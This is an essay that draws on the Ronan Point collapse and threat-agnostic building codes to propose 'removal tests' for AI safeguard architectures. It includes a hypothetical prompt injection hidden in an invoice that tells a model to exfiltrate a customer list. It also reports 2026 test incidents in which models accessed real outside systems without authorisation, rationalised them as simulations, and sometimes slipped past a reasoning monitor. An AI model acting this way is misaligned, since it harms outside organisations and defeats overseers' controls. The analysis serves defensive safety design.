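# Designing AI safeguards for hazards nobody has enumerated

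## How building codes came to require survival without naming a cause

Building codes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere contain rules that require designers to show that most of a building would stay up if it lost one supporting part, such as a column or a length of wall. The rules don't specify a cause, so the calculation is the same whether a gas explosion or a lorry removed the part. Engineers call these rules threat-independent or scenario-independent, and "threat-agnostic requirement" means the same thing. The rules depend on a distinction between a hazard, which is an event or condition that can start a failure, and a local failure, which is the loss of one part, whatever its cause.

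England and Wales adopted their first building regulations of this type in 1970, two years after part of a London tower block collapsed, and engineers now have more than fifty years of experience with the approach. It may also be useful for AI safeguards. Companies that run AI models use several safeguards, any of which can fail for reasons the company did not foresee. A rule that covered the loss of a safeguard for any reason would not depend on a complete list of reasons.

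### The collapse at Ronan Point

Ronan Point was a block of council flats in Canning Town, east London. It had 22 floors of flats above a concrete podium containing garages, which is why some accounts count 23 or 24 storeys, according to the Building Research Establishment's *The structure of Ronan Point and other Taylor Woodrow-Anglian buildings* (1985). The contractor, Taylor Woodrow-Anglian, used a Danish system in which large factory-cast concrete panels formed both the walls and the floors. The flats had no separate frame of columns and beams. The wall panels held up the floors and walls above them, and the stability of the whole block depended on the joints between panels. The council completed the block on 11 March 1968, according to London Museum's *Built to fail*, and it failed about two months later.

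At about 5.45 on the morning of 16 May 1968, gas exploded in a flat on the 18th floor. Building's *What went wrong and why* (1968), a trade magazine's summary of the official inquiry, gives the sequence. Gas had leaked from a faulty nut on the hose joining the cooker to the supply, and the tenant, Ivy Hodge, lit a match. The blast blew out the kitchen's outer walls, which carried no load, and the flank wall beside the living room and bedroom, which supported the corner of the floor above. That floor fell, and the walls and floors higher up lost their support and fell too. The weight and impact of the debris then broke the floors below, one after another, down to the podium.

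The collapse killed five people, four immediately and one later in hospital, and injured 17 others. Some accounts, including the Concrete Centre's *Ronan Point remembered* (2018), give four deaths. The toll could have been much higher, but the collapse destroyed the living rooms while most residents were asleep in their bedrooms.

The explosion was small. Apps and Brack report in *The LPS files*, a 2025 investigation for the magazine Inside Housing, that the contractor at first claimed a force of 600 pounds per square inch. Engineers later estimated it at about three. Hodge, who was in the kitchen, survived with minor burns to her hands.

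### What the inquiry found

The government appointed a three-member tribunal under the barrister Hugh Griffiths. The housing minister, Anthony Greenwood, presented its findings to the House of Commons in November 1968 (Hansard, 1968). The tribunal traced the explosion to gas. It attributed the extent of the collapse to the way the building behaved after losing a wall, which it found was "inherent in its design" and did not result from faulty workmanship.

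In a draft minute to the Prime Minister, reproduced in the National Archives' *Ronan Point collapse*, officials wrote that those concerned with tall panel flats "had not applied their minds" to this danger. The tribunal described a "blind spot" and declined to blame the designers alone. It wrote that they had believed a building must be safe if it complied with the regulations and codes of practice.

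The way engineers normally worked helps explain this belief. They determined the loads a building was likely to carry, designed for those loads, and added a margin of safety. This method depends on the list of loads being complete and accurate, and the list had at least two weaknesses. Using it did not lead designers to consider what would happen if an explosion removed a wall. Its wind figures were also out of date, because the wind code was written in 1952, when Britain had very few tall buildings, and did not allow for the stronger winds that such buildings meet.

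Later evidence complicates the tribunal's finding on workmanship. When Newham dismantled the block in 1986, investigators found newspaper and rubbish in joints that should have contained concrete. Apps and Brack also uncovered a 1964 note in which a government technician reported four or five inadequate joints on a single floor at a different site, in Rugby. It now seems likely that design and workmanship both contributed. Poor workmanship matters for any remedy that relies on the rest of the structure to carry the load of a lost part, because the same builders made the remaining joints.

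Even the match is in some doubt. Hodge never remembered lighting one, and 18 residents reported hearing two explosions. The architect Sam Webb, who campaigned for the residents of these blocks, believed that an electrical fault caused a first, smaller explosion, which released the gas for a second. Nobody has settled the question. Unlike a rule about gas cookers, a rule about the loss of a wall does not depend on the answer.

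In August 1968, before the tribunal had reported, the government started with the gas, advising councils to cut off the supply to blocks that appeared to be at risk. Officials had then identified about 50. By November the tribunal had pointed out that fire or wind might also start a collapse, and Greenwood expected councils to assess as many as 200 blocks.

Keeping the hazard out of buildings also proved hard. Official advice allowed blocks without gas to meet half the strength standard for blocks with it, and councils repaired Ronan Point and five similar towers, among others, to the lower standard. Hansard (1984) records a later minister's statement that tenants were increasingly using bottled-gas heaters, despite repeated warnings that began with the inquiry report. The lower standard depended on keeping gas out of the buildings, which the owners could not guarantee.

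As a more general remedy, the tribunal recommended that designers put enough steel reinforcement across the joints to tie the panels together, and arrange the walls so that loads could reach the ground by another route if one part failed. In July, Building (1968) reported the evidence of Robert Hartland, an engineer who had tested the joints. He thought it was practical to protect the floors below a failure but difficult to prevent a collapse above it.

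### The Fifth Amendment

The government set out its approach in advice to councils in November 1968, then made it law. The Building (Fifth Amendment) Regulations 1970 took effect on 1 April 1970, according to a notice in The Structural Engineer, *Building (Fifth Amendment) Regulations 1970* (1970). They applied to every building of five or more storeys, counting basements. *Review of international research on structural robustness and disproportionate collapse* (2011), which the engineering firm Arup wrote for the UK government, quotes the regulations at length.

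To comply, a designer imagined removing one structural member, such as the part of a column between two floors. Any resulting structural failure had to stay within that member's storey and the storeys directly above and below, and could affect no more than a set floor area in each. The designer then put the member back and repeated the exercise with the next one. Where a removal would cause more damage than the limits allowed, the member could stay as the sole support if it could withstand an extra load of 5 pounds per square inch (about 34 kilopascals) from any direction. A single building could use both methods, with alternative support for most members and extra strength for a few.

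The regulations do not mention explosions. When MPs debated them in March 1970, several assumed they were meant to guard against gas explosions and complained that they would burden buildings where that risk was negligible. Reginald Freeson, a junior minister, rejected this reading, saying the proposals were "primarily aimed at protection against the effects of damage, however it is caused" (Hansard, 1970).

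Freeson also explained why the rule covered every form of construction. The tribunal had thought that buildings with steel or concrete frames, the great majority of tall buildings, were not liable to this kind of collapse. But the government's advisory committee argued that while most framed and brick buildings might well be safe, some were not, and that a building that already met the requirement would bear no additional burden. The five-storey threshold had a weaker basis. The tribunal had recommended action on existing blocks of seven storeys and above, while some of the organisations the ministry consulted wanted a limit below five. When an MP asked why a four-storey building should be exempt, Freeson could offer only a balance of professional judgment.

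The Fifth Amendment was less independent of causes than Freeson's phrase suggests. Its first option was fully independent, but the second relied on a figure from the Ronan Point inquiry. Freeson conceded that this figure was the only basis available until further research provided a better one. A structural member with this extra strength could resist a blast of about the expected size, but a larger force might still destroy it, and the regulations set no limit on the damage that would follow.

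The rule also considered the loss of only one structural member at a time, so it did not cover an event that removed two neighbouring columns. In the debate, the MP Renée Short argued more broadly that a designer could comply with the amendment and still produce an unsafe building. Other MPs objected that the rule fixed technical details in law, and would have preferred a general duty supported by codes of practice.

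### Disproportionate collapse, progressive collapse and robustness

In the debates after Ronan Point, people used "progressive collapse" to describe nearly everything that had gone wrong. Engineers now distinguish two ideas within that term, and Arup defines both.

A progressive collapse spreads from one part of a structure to another. It may travel sideways from one bay to the next (a bay is the area of floor between neighbouring columns), or vertically, when a falling floor breaks the one beneath. A disproportionate collapse is one that an observer judges too large for the event that started it. Unlike "progressive", this term describes the consequences of the collapse rather than its mechanism.

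The collapse at Ronan Point was both progressive and disproportionate, but a collapse can be one without the other. Suppose a large vehicle bomb destroys a column at street level, and one bay of floor falls and pulls down the next two before the collapse stops. This collapse is progressive because it spread, but many people would consider the loss of three bays proportionate to a large bomb. Now suppose a minor impact breaks the supports of a single bay, which falls without affecting its neighbours. In a building with columns every 6 metres, a common spacing in the past, the loss is 36 square metres. Modern offices can have bays of 13.5 by 18 metres, where the same accident would bring down 243 square metres of floor. That might reasonably count as disproportionate even though the collapse was not progressive.

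Robustness is the quality that prevents disproportionate collapse. Arup describes it as insensitivity to local failure, meaning that modest damage causes only a similarly modest change in how the structure behaves. Robustness differs from strength, since a very strong building may still depend entirely on one column, while a lighter one may be robust because its parts can share the load when one fails. The Eurocodes, the European standards for structural design, define robustness as the ability to withstand events such as fire, explosion, impact and human error without damage out of proportion to the cause. Arup notes that this definition allows for total collapse under an extreme hazard.

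To decide whether damage is disproportionate to its cause, someone has to know the cause and judge its size. The Fifth Amendment avoided this by fixing both the local failure (one member gone) and the permissible damage (a limited area on three storeys), so a designer could check a building without considering any cause. Since 1985 the regulations for England and Wales have required that an accident not cause damage disproportionate to its cause. But the official guidance has kept fixed limits on the damage, and in practice designers check against those.

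That guidance has also grown. In 2004 the government extended it from buildings of five or more storeys to almost all buildings, with measures that depend on size and use. Designers now have four main routes:

- Ties are continuous connections that hold the parts of a building together under tension.
- An alternate load path is a route by which the remaining structure carries the load of a lost part, and designers look for one by means of a removal test, in which they assume that one part is gone and check what still holds.
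- A key element is a part whose loss would cause intolerable damage, and which the designer therefore strengthens specially.
- A systematic risk assessment is a study of the hazards that a particular building may face, which the guidance for England and Wales introduced for the largest buildings, including those above 15 storeys.

The Scottish Government's *Building Standards technical handbook 2017* (2017) sets out the first three in very similar terms. The fourth, for buildings where a collapse would be worst, partly returns to the older method. Alongside a threat-agnostic check, it requires an assessment of the normal hazards that designers can reasonably foresee and any abnormal ones.

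### Safeguards around an AI model

An AI service also has parts that can fail. Its main part is a model, a trained program that reads text or other input and produces answers or actions. Developers add safeguard layers rather than relying on the model alone to behave well. Each layer is a separate measure meant to stop harm that the others miss, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or limiting the files it can open.

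A monitor is a safeguard layer that checks a model's inputs, outputs, or actions and flags or blocks some of them. Many monitors are themselves AI models, often smaller and cheaper to run than the model they check. The deployment architecture is how a running service arranges the model, its monitors, its permissions, its isolation from other systems, and the points where a person reviews its work.

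Suppose a company uses an AI model to handle its correspondence with suppliers. An employee asks it to check this month's invoices and send each supplier a confirmation. A first monitor finds nothing wrong with the request and lets it through. One of the invoices contains hidden text, planted by an outsider, instructing the model to attach the company's customer list to its reply. The model's training should lead it to ignore the instruction, but this time it does not. It tries to open the customer list but cannot, because the company has given it permission to read only the invoice folder. If an administrator had granted wider access by mistake, the model would have attached the list to an email. A second monitor, which checks outgoing messages, would then have held the email for an employee to review.

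In this example, the company can lose either the permission limit or the second monitor and the customer list will still stay where it is. It doesn't matter whether the monitor crashed, a software update disabled it, or the outsider found wording it doesn't recognise. The company would have less protection if the hidden text asked the model to send one supplier's invoices to another. The model needs to read the invoices to do its job, so the permission limit wouldn't help. Once the model's training had failed, only the second monitor could prevent the harm, much as a single flank wall supported the corner of Ronan Point.

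How safeguards are arranged matters as much as which ones are used. Two companies might use the same model and monitors, but one holds each email until the monitor has checked it, while the other sends the email immediately and checks it afterwards. The second company's monitor can only report a leak that has already happened.

A regulator, a customer or a developer might be able to require an AI service to survive the loss of any one of its safeguards. The test would resemble the removal test in the Fifth Amendment. An assessor would take away one safeguard at a time, without asking why it might fail, and check whether the remaining ones kept the harm within a stated limit.

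## Deciding when to leave the cause out of a requirement

A requirement that leaves out causes also leaves out useful knowledge. An engineer who knows that a building stands beside a busy road can protect it against lorries, but a rule that the building must survive losing a column doesn't use that fact. Whether such a rule is worth having depends on where the risk of collapse comes from. Structural reliability, the study of how likely structures are to fail, has a standard way of dividing that risk into parts.

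### The risk chain

The American engineer Bruce Ellingwood applied this method to progressive collapse in a paper for a 2002 workshop, which Arup summarises. For each hazard, an engineer multiplies three numbers: how often the hazard occurs in a year, the chance that it causes a local failure, and the chance that the local failure leads to collapse. The engineer then adds up the results for all the hazards:

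yearly chance of collapse = Σ λ(H) × P(local failure | H) × P(collapse | local failure, H)

H is a hazard, λ(H) is its yearly rate, and Σ is the sum over all hazards. P means "the chance of", and the vertical bar means "given". The sum is strictly a rate, but for rare events the rate and the chance are almost equal.

Ellingwood suggested that society does not normally regulate risks below about one in ten million a year. He also gave approximate yearly rates for several hazards, including 2 gas explosions per 100,000 dwellings, 2 bomb explosions per million dwellings and 6 vehicle collisions per 10,000 buildings. He meant these only as illustrations, and Arup points out that he did not substantiate them, that all the data predated 1991, and that the paper does not explain how to estimate a sound rate for terrorist bombs. The nuclear and oil industries can estimate many failure rates from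 their own records, but structural engineers have much less data.

Different safety measures act on different factors. Keeping gas out of a building lowers the rate of explosions. Bollards lower the chance that a lorry leaving the road will break a column. Ties and alternate load paths lower the chance that a broken column will bring down much else. A threat-agnostic requirement limits only this last factor, and does so indirectly, because a removal test gives a pass or a fail under a set load rather than a probability.

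A numerical example shows the benefit. At Ellingwood's rates, a block of 100 flats would have 2,000 gas explosions, 600 vehicle collisions and 200 bombs in a million years. If we assume for illustration that one in ten of the gas explosions and collisions destroys a supporting part, and one in five of the bombs does, there would be 200, 60 and 40 local failures, or 300 in all. If one local failure in ten leads to collapse, the block would collapse 30 times in a million years.

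This total covers only the listed hazards. Unlisted hazards cause additional local failures at an unknown rate. The table compares two measures under three guesses at that rate. One removes the gas, and the other adds alternate load paths so that only one local failure in a hundred leads to collapse.

| Local failures from unlisted hazards, per million years | Collapses with no new measure | Collapses with gas removed | Collapses with alternate load paths |
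|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| 100 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 130 | 110 | 13 |

Removing the gas prevents two thirds of the collapses if the list is complete, but fewer than one in six if unlisted hazards cause 1,000 local failures. The alternate load paths cut collapses from both listed and unlisted hazards tenfold in every row, and the designer doesn't need to know how many come from unlisted ones.

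The designer does need to know it to say how safe the building is, because a tenfold reduction in an unknown risk leaves the risk unknown. Even the best result in the table, 3 collapses in a million years, is 30 times the rate that Ellingwood suggested society does not try to reduce.

### When the cause still matters

The example treats the last factor in the formula, the chance of collapse given the local failure and the hazard, as the same for every hazard. Under this premise, a building that has lost a column is equally likely to collapse whatever removed the column. The premise is often roughly true, but it fails in at least two situations.

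The Fifth Amendment left out the case where one event destroys several parts. Suppose that, of the 1,000 local failures from unlisted hazards, 100 involve two neighbouring columns, and that half of these bring the building down whether or not it has the new load paths. Without the new load paths, unlisted hazards cause 140 collapses, 90 from single losses and 50 from double ones. With them, collapses from single losses fall tenfold to 9, but the 50 from double losses remain. The total is then 59, a reduction by a factor of less than two and a half.

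A hazard may also weaken the parts it leaves standing. An explosion can lift floor slabs off their supports and drop them back, which puts far more load on the structure than the loss of a column alone. Fire is more common, and it weakens the steel or concrete beams and columns around the one that fails by heating them, whereas the standard removal test assumes that the surviving parts are sound. Serious fires are too frequent to ignore. Ellingwood's illustrative rate for fully developed fires is 5 per 100 million square metres of floor a year. A block with 10,000 square metres of floor would therefore have 500 fires in a million years, close to the figure for vehicle collisions.

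The speed of the loss matters too. Designers commonly assume that the column disappears instantly, which tends to be cautious because instant loss is harsher on the remaining structure than gradual failure. Arup recommended research into whether this assumption is a suitable upper limit, and whether engineers can treat the loss of a column and the redistribution of its load as independent events.

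Engineers deal with these gaps with two kinds of analysis. A scenario-independent analysis, such as the removal test, sets a minimum level of robustness against any event. In a scenario-dependent analysis, engineers start from a particular hazard, work out the damage it would do, and calculate what would follow. Arup describes the second as an addition to the first, for buildings where specific events are a concern.

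Under Arup's internal guidance for the largest and most heavily occupied buildings, written by Jones and Wainwright in 2006, the engineer lists events that could threaten the building, given its location and use. The engineer then looks at which critical parts each event could reach. Starting from the critical parts may also bring to mind events the engineer had missed. The engineer rates each hazard for likelihood and severity and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the remedy may be as simple as bollards or a greater distance from the road. But the building must have ties whatever hazards are on the list.

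In a 2006 paper cited by Arup, Maes and colleagues argue that engineers must identify the specific hazards and departures from design assumptions before they analyse robustness. This makes fuller use of what is known about a building, but it also makes the analysis depend on a complete list of hazards again. In the 1970s Leyendecker and Ellingwood, two American research engineers, compared providing alternate paths with strengthening individual parts to resist a specified load, and concluded that alternate paths gave designers more flexibility.

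The case for leaving out the cause is strongest when the list of hazards is likely to be incomplete and the effects of losing a part depend mainly on which part is lost. If a known hazard would disable several parts or weaken the rest, the designer has to consider that hazard specifically.

### Vrouwenvelder's criticism

It is less clear whether robustness rules are worth their cost. Vrouwenvelder (2021), in *The Weakness of Robustness*, sees some basic logic in the rules but calls their background "quite weak". Many studies examine how structures behave under extreme conditions, but relatively few examine whether the required measures are effective or cost-efficient. He finds researchers' reluctance to study this question understandable, given how uncertain the underlying numbers are, but wants it higher on research agendas.

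In the example above, suppose a collapse would cost £100 million, counting lives and property. If there are no unlisted hazards, the alternate load paths prevent 27 collapses in a million years, which is worth £2,700 a year for each building. If unlisted hazards cause 1,000 local failures in that time, the load paths prevent 117 collapses and are worth £11,700 a year. Requiring a developer to spend the equivalent of £5,000 a year on them would be wasteful in the first case and worthwhile in the second. A government therefore can't use the reasoning that lets a designer ignore the unknown rate to decide how much designers must spend.

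Defenders of the rules can reply that they never claimed so much. Arup describes the loss of a single column as a standard measure of robustness that nobody claims is appropriate everywhere. It reports that several researchers, including Ellingwood, consider the measure representative enough to provide a satisfactory minimum. Defenders can add that the obvious alternative, a full cost-benefit calculation, needs hazard rates that engineers lack. A government that waited for those rates would meanwhile protect people only against the hazards it had thought of.

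This is a reasonable defence of having a minimum, but it rests on expert judgement and doesn't show that the present minimum is right. Arup itself recommended that the government assess whether designing for the loss of one element was still appropriate, because modern buildings have longer spans and lighter connections than those of 1970.

### Named risks in AI safety frameworks

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies for keeping the risks from their models at a level they consider acceptable. Most start from a list of threats. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes the usual steps. The company names the threats that concern it most, typically the use of its models in chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over the models. For each threat, it describes the capabilities that would make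 a model dangerous and designs tests to detect them. It also specifies safeguards for each capability threshold and commits to applying them when a model reaches it.

Frameworks have developed since then but keep this structure. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) describes the thresholds used by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as clear internal triggers for stronger safeguards, and credits the companies with promising to withhold a model if the safeguards are missing. But he finds that the arrangements remain "siloed by hazard category". The frameworks have no explicit triggers or response plans for cases that fall between the categories. His examples include a cyberattack that disrupts safety procedures in a biological laboratory, and a model that copies itself out of the company's control but then fails to improve itself.

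These frameworks do offer some protection against risks that nobody has named. The companies monitor their models after release and use what they learn from adversarial testing to improve their safeguards, and either the monitoring or the testing may reveal a new kind of harm. A safeguard adopted for one threat may also work against another. But the frameworks require a new safeguard only when a model crosses a listed threshold, so they don't require one for a danger that has no threshold.

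The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also search for other large-scale risks through a set process and develop scenarios for each one they identify. But they still assess risks one by one, and they develop no scenario for a hazard that the search misses.

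The risk chain applies to an AI service with little change. Its three factors are the rate of a hazard, the chance that the hazard disables a safeguard, and the chance that harm follows once the safeguard is gone. Frameworks address the first two factors for the threats they name. A threat-agnostic requirement, such as a removal test, would address the third for threats of any kind.

### The test-environment incidents of 2026

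We can test this idea against a series of failures in 2026. On 30 July Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve secret information from another machine in a fictional setting. They took place in, or involved, an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside testing company. In September Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, which the company's first search had missed, and analysed the original three in depth.

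The assumption that the model was isolated was wrong. Each prompt said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that stop its released models from helping with cyberattacks, which is standard in such tests because the safeguards would obstruct them. Without isolation, little remained inside the test arrangement to prevent harm except the model's own judgement.

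That judgement proved unreliable. One model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, spent a long time checking whether the internet it could reach was real and wrongly decided that it was a replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped, but it usually carried on when researchers re-ran it from points in the same transcript. A second model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, partly because the fictional target had the same name.

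Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which kept describing the real internet as a simulation despite extensive evidence that it was real. When researchers showed the same evidence to separate copies of the model, one item at a time, the copies classified 79% of the items as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly reached that conclusion at about 1% of its steps.

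Anthropic then built simulated versions of the situation. In one, which had no solution within its permitted scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These figures roughly estimate the last factor in the risk chain, for a test in which isolation has failed and the usual safeguards are off. They may not carry over to real systems, since the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Even so, 30% is a high chance of harm after the loss of a single safeguard.

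Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. Six of them, about one in 23,500, produced the three incidents, a rate that would have seemed reassuring. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) warn in *Unsafe at any AUC* that organisations often calculate risk by multiplying the failure probabilities of individual components, assume that each is low, and then ignore the result. A removal test guards against this because the assessor must assume that the component has already failed.

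To apply the test to these exercises, an assessor would have assumed that the isolation was gone and asked what would stop the model from harming an outsider. The assessor would not have needed to foresee a misconfiguration.

Anthropic's later checks suggest that other safeguards could have blocked or caught the main incidents. The misuse filters it supplies with Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked all three, and the filters that block dangerous actions in its coding product would have blocked two. A new set of live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, although Anthropic ran this check already knowing what had happened. A separate set of monitors, which review a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because they classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. Safeguards that share a weakness like this may fail together.

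The incidents also show where the premise behind the removal test fails. The prompts still stated that there was no internet access, which gave the models a reason to dismiss evidence that they were online. The mistake that removed the isolation probably also weakened the remaining safeguard, the models' judgement, much as a fire that destroys one column weakens those around it.

Anthropic's experiments partly support this reading. When researchers added hints that the system was real, Mythos 5 became more likely to say so but hardly changed what it did. When they added a line stating that the machine was on the public internet, it always abandoned its original route, though in 22% of cases it looked for a simulated way to reach the same goal. An assessor who tested the model with an accurate prompt would therefore have overestimated its judgement.

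This calls for a scenario-dependent test as well, and Anthropic has added one to its pre-release checks. The test is a misconfigured exercise with no solution inside its scope. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not anticipate the incidents in its earlier tests and that other gaps probably remain.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a related incident that the removal test does not cover. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5, again without its usual cyber safeguards, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. This time the testers had deliberately given it internet access, so no isolation had failed and the test would have had none to remove. Kroll and colleagues make the general point that accidents can happen when every component works as specified.

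They also question how often disasters come from unforeseeable hazards. In the cases they review, including the Challenger space shuttle and the Therac-25 radiation machine, people knew about the dangers but organisations failed to act. A misconfigured network is not an unusual hazard either. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) treats the incidents as a problem in the supply of test environments, since all four came from a single partner. A diligent reviewer could have listed that problem in advance.

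This means threat-agnostic rules may be needed less for hazards nobody has imagined than for known ones that people have dismissed as too unlikely. MPs in 1970 made a similar judgement about gas explosions in ordinary buildings. But an organisation that ignores known hazards may also ignore the result of a removal test unless someone outside it can insist that it act.

### Planning without a complete list

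Several researchers have proposed ways for AI developers to manage risks that they cannot list or measure. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, begin with the conventional definition of risk, which multiplies the yearly frequency of each possible adverse event by its consequences and adds up the results. Calculating this sum requires listing every event, which they consider impractical for systems built on large language models, particularly when an attacker can adapt to the defences.

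They turn instead to a catalogue of more than 100 strategies from engineering, medicine, military science and other fields that don't require probabilities. The catalogue has five groups:

- structural strategies, such as layered defences and designs that move to a safe state when something goes wrong
- reactive strategies, which detect an event and limit its effects
- formal procedures for finding risks, such as checklists and fault trees
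- strategies against an adaptive opponent, such as deception and randomisation
- long-term strategies, such as building and testing a series of prototypes

The evidence for the catalogue's usefulness is limited. In an earlier study, Shi and Gutfraind applied it to an existing system that answered questions from stored documents, to reduce false statements. They judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, which had already used or considered another 31%. That suggests the catalogue can help engineers find options they have overlooked, but they didn't examine security against attackers. Gutfraind and Bier expect developers to move towards using probabilities as they gather data, because measures chosen that way may cost less for the same benefit.

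Such a catalogue helps a designer find safeguards, but it doesn't set a standard that the finished system must meet. A developer could adopt a dozen of the strategies and still have a service that depended entirely on one of them. A removal test would check for that dependence, and the developer could then use the catalogue to help fix any problems found.

Mengesha focuses on what happens after prevention fails. He still regards prevention as the most valuable investment against the gravest risks, but argues that even prevention that is 99% reliable would be unlikely to contain every failure. He also argues that AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments have hardly begun to plan a joint response. Everyone would benefit from such planning, but no single firm gains enough from it to pay for it.

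His remedy is a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would choose a set of scenarios, and each organisation would file a plan stating what would trigger action, what it would do and what resources it would commit. The registry would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Organisations with good plans might find it easier to win government contracts, and those that failed to act on a declared trigger might forfeit a bond.

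The registry is only a proposal, and it too depends on someone choosing the scenarios. The panel's wording would make a large difference. "A foreign intelligence service steals a model" names a cause, so a plan for it may be of little use if an employee leaks the model or the model copies itself. If the scenario instead describes a condition, such as "A copy of the model is running outside the company's control", much of the response would be the same whatever the cause. Responders would need to find the copy, warn those it might harm and cut off its access to computing power. Some details would still depend on the cause, since a thief may hide the copy and an employee may be willing to help recover it.

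## Choosing what to remove and how much damage to tolerate

A designer can't apply a requirement that describes a condition, such as the loss of a column, until someone has defined how much of the structure to remove and how much floor may then fall. Building codes set figures for both, some of which are based on little more than convention.

### The size and position of the lost part

Each storey-high length of column counts as one part, but a long wall has no natural divisions. The Fifth Amendment counted the length of wall between supports as one part, up to a limit of 2.25 times the storey height. With storeys 2.6 metres high, a designer had to remove at most 5.85 metres of wall.

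Later guidance in England and Wales, which Arup quotes, covers each supporting column, each beam that carries one or more columns, and any "nominal length" of load-bearing wall, but no longer covers beams that carry only floor. As in 1970, the designer removes these elements one at a time. The cap of 2.25 storey heights on the nominal length applies to reinforced concrete walls and to internal walls of masonry or studs, but for an external masonry wall the nominal length is the whole length between supports.

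American federal guidance defines the part in similar terms but is more selective about where to remove it. The General Services Administration, which manages government offices, sets out its rules in *Alternate Path Analysis & Design Guidelines for Progressive Collapse Resistance* (2013). The designer removes the clear height of a column and assumes that the beams above it stay joined across the gap, although most explosions would cause less clean damage. If another column stands within 30% of the bay's longest dimension (2.7 metres in a bay 9 metres long), the designer must remove both together.

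GSA sets the removal positions according to a building's security level, which runs from I to V and reflects the building's importance and its attractiveness as a target. Levels I and II need no removal test. At levels III and IV, in buildings of four or more storeys, the designer removes outer columns on the lowest storey above ground: near the middle of a long side and a short side, at a corner, and next to a corner. The designer removes inner columns only in underground car parks, loading docks and areas that the public can enter without screening. The designer must also judge which other columns are critical, such as those where the bay size changes abruptly. Level V buildings need the test for both inner and outer columns on every floor.

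*Structural Engineering* (2023), the US Department of Defense's criteria for its own buildings, followed a similar pattern after a revision in January 2026. In one category of building, the designer considers the loss of any single main member that is on the perimeter or exposed to the public. In the highest category, the designer considers the loss of any single main member anywhere in the building, and must also consider losing two at once on the perimeter and in exposed places. This partly closes the gap the Fifth Amendment left for double losses.

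These American rules apply whatever destroyed the column, but they select which columns to test by assuming an attacker who arrives by vehicle or walks in from the street. This saves work but makes the rules less independent of cause, since a fire on the sixth floor could destroy a column that nobody had tested. GSA partly compensates by requiring designers to spread resistance up the height of the building. It also lets some projects strengthen columns against a defined explosion instead of running the test. The Defense Department ruled out that kind of alternative. It adopted a civil engineers' standard, ASCE (2023), that offers both threat-specific and non-threat-specific methods, but it deleted the threat-specific damage scenarios so that all its buildings would reach the same minimum.

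### The floor that may fall

The Fifth Amendment allowed structural failure on three storeys and limited it on each to 750 square feet or 15% of the floor area, whichever was less. Guidance issued in 1985 converted the 750 square feet to 70 square metres. The limit was therefore 45 square metres on a storey of 300 square metres, and 70 square metres on a storey of 2,000.

In 2013 the government raised England's limit from 70 square metres to 100 by amending Approved Document A, the official guidance on structural safety, according to the design guide *Masonry design for regulation A3*. Planning Portal's *Approved Document A* (2013) lists no later amendment. The 15% limit remains, and Scottish Government guidance also uses 15% and 100 square metres.

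Arup explains that 70 square metres is about two bays of 6 by 6 metres, the area that would fall if a perimeter column failed and took down only the bays it supported. It says the Eurocodes had already raised the limit to 100 square metres, roughly two bays of 7.5 by 7.5 metres, because designers with longer spans found the old limit hard to meet. Arup says this was not a deliberate decision to accept more risk. But its figures for a typical office imply about one person per 10 square metres, so the area allowed to collapse on each affected storey grew from one holding about seven people to one holding about ten.

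A single limit is also the same for inner and outer columns. An inner column usually supports four bays, or 144 square metres on the old grid, so the damage from losing one exceeds either limit unless the structure can bridge the gap. Arup considers separate limits more logical. For existing buildings, GSA limits damage to 15% of the floor for an outer column and 30% for an inner one, and confines it to the bays beside the lost column on the floor directly above.

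GSA is stricter for new buildings, where no remaining element may exceed its permitted load or deformation. The Defense Department also forbids partial collapse in the two categories described above, partly to simplify the designer's work. A designer who allows some floor to fall must calculate where the debris will land and whether the floor below can take it, which is very difficult.

### Which buildings must meet the requirement

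Requirements rise with a building's class. Arup describes the four classes that the government introduced in 2004. The 2013 amendment replaced them with "consequence classes".

| Class in 2004 | Typical buildings | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single-family houses up to four storeys, farm buildings | Ordinary structural rules only |
| 2A | Most other buildings up to four storeys | Horizontal ties, or floors anchored to the walls |
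| 2B | Most buildings of five to 15 storeys | Horizontal ties, plus either vertical ties or a removal test |
| 3 | Buildings above 15 storeys, grandstands for more than 5,000 people, buildings containing hazardous substances | A systematic risk assessment |

The removal test is only one option in class 2B, and Arup reports that designers usually provide ties instead. The requirements also don't always get stricter as the class rises. Read literally, the edition that Arup reviewed let a class 3 building omit even the ties that class 2A required, although Arup thinks nobody intended this.

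A more basic criticism concerns the storey count. Arup describes it as a convenient proxy for the number of people in a building and the time they need to get out. Two ten-storey buildings may hold very different numbers of people, but a storey is easier to define than a typical day's occupancy. Even so, engineers disagree about whether to count mezzanines, rooms in the roof and floors that hold only machinery. The housebuilders' warranty body NHBC advised that a specially strengthened ground floor need not count, so a five-storey block could be treated as a four-storey one and avoid the class 2B requirements. Arup called this advice "particularly ill-advised", because ground-floor columns carry the most weight and are the easiest for a vehicle to hit.

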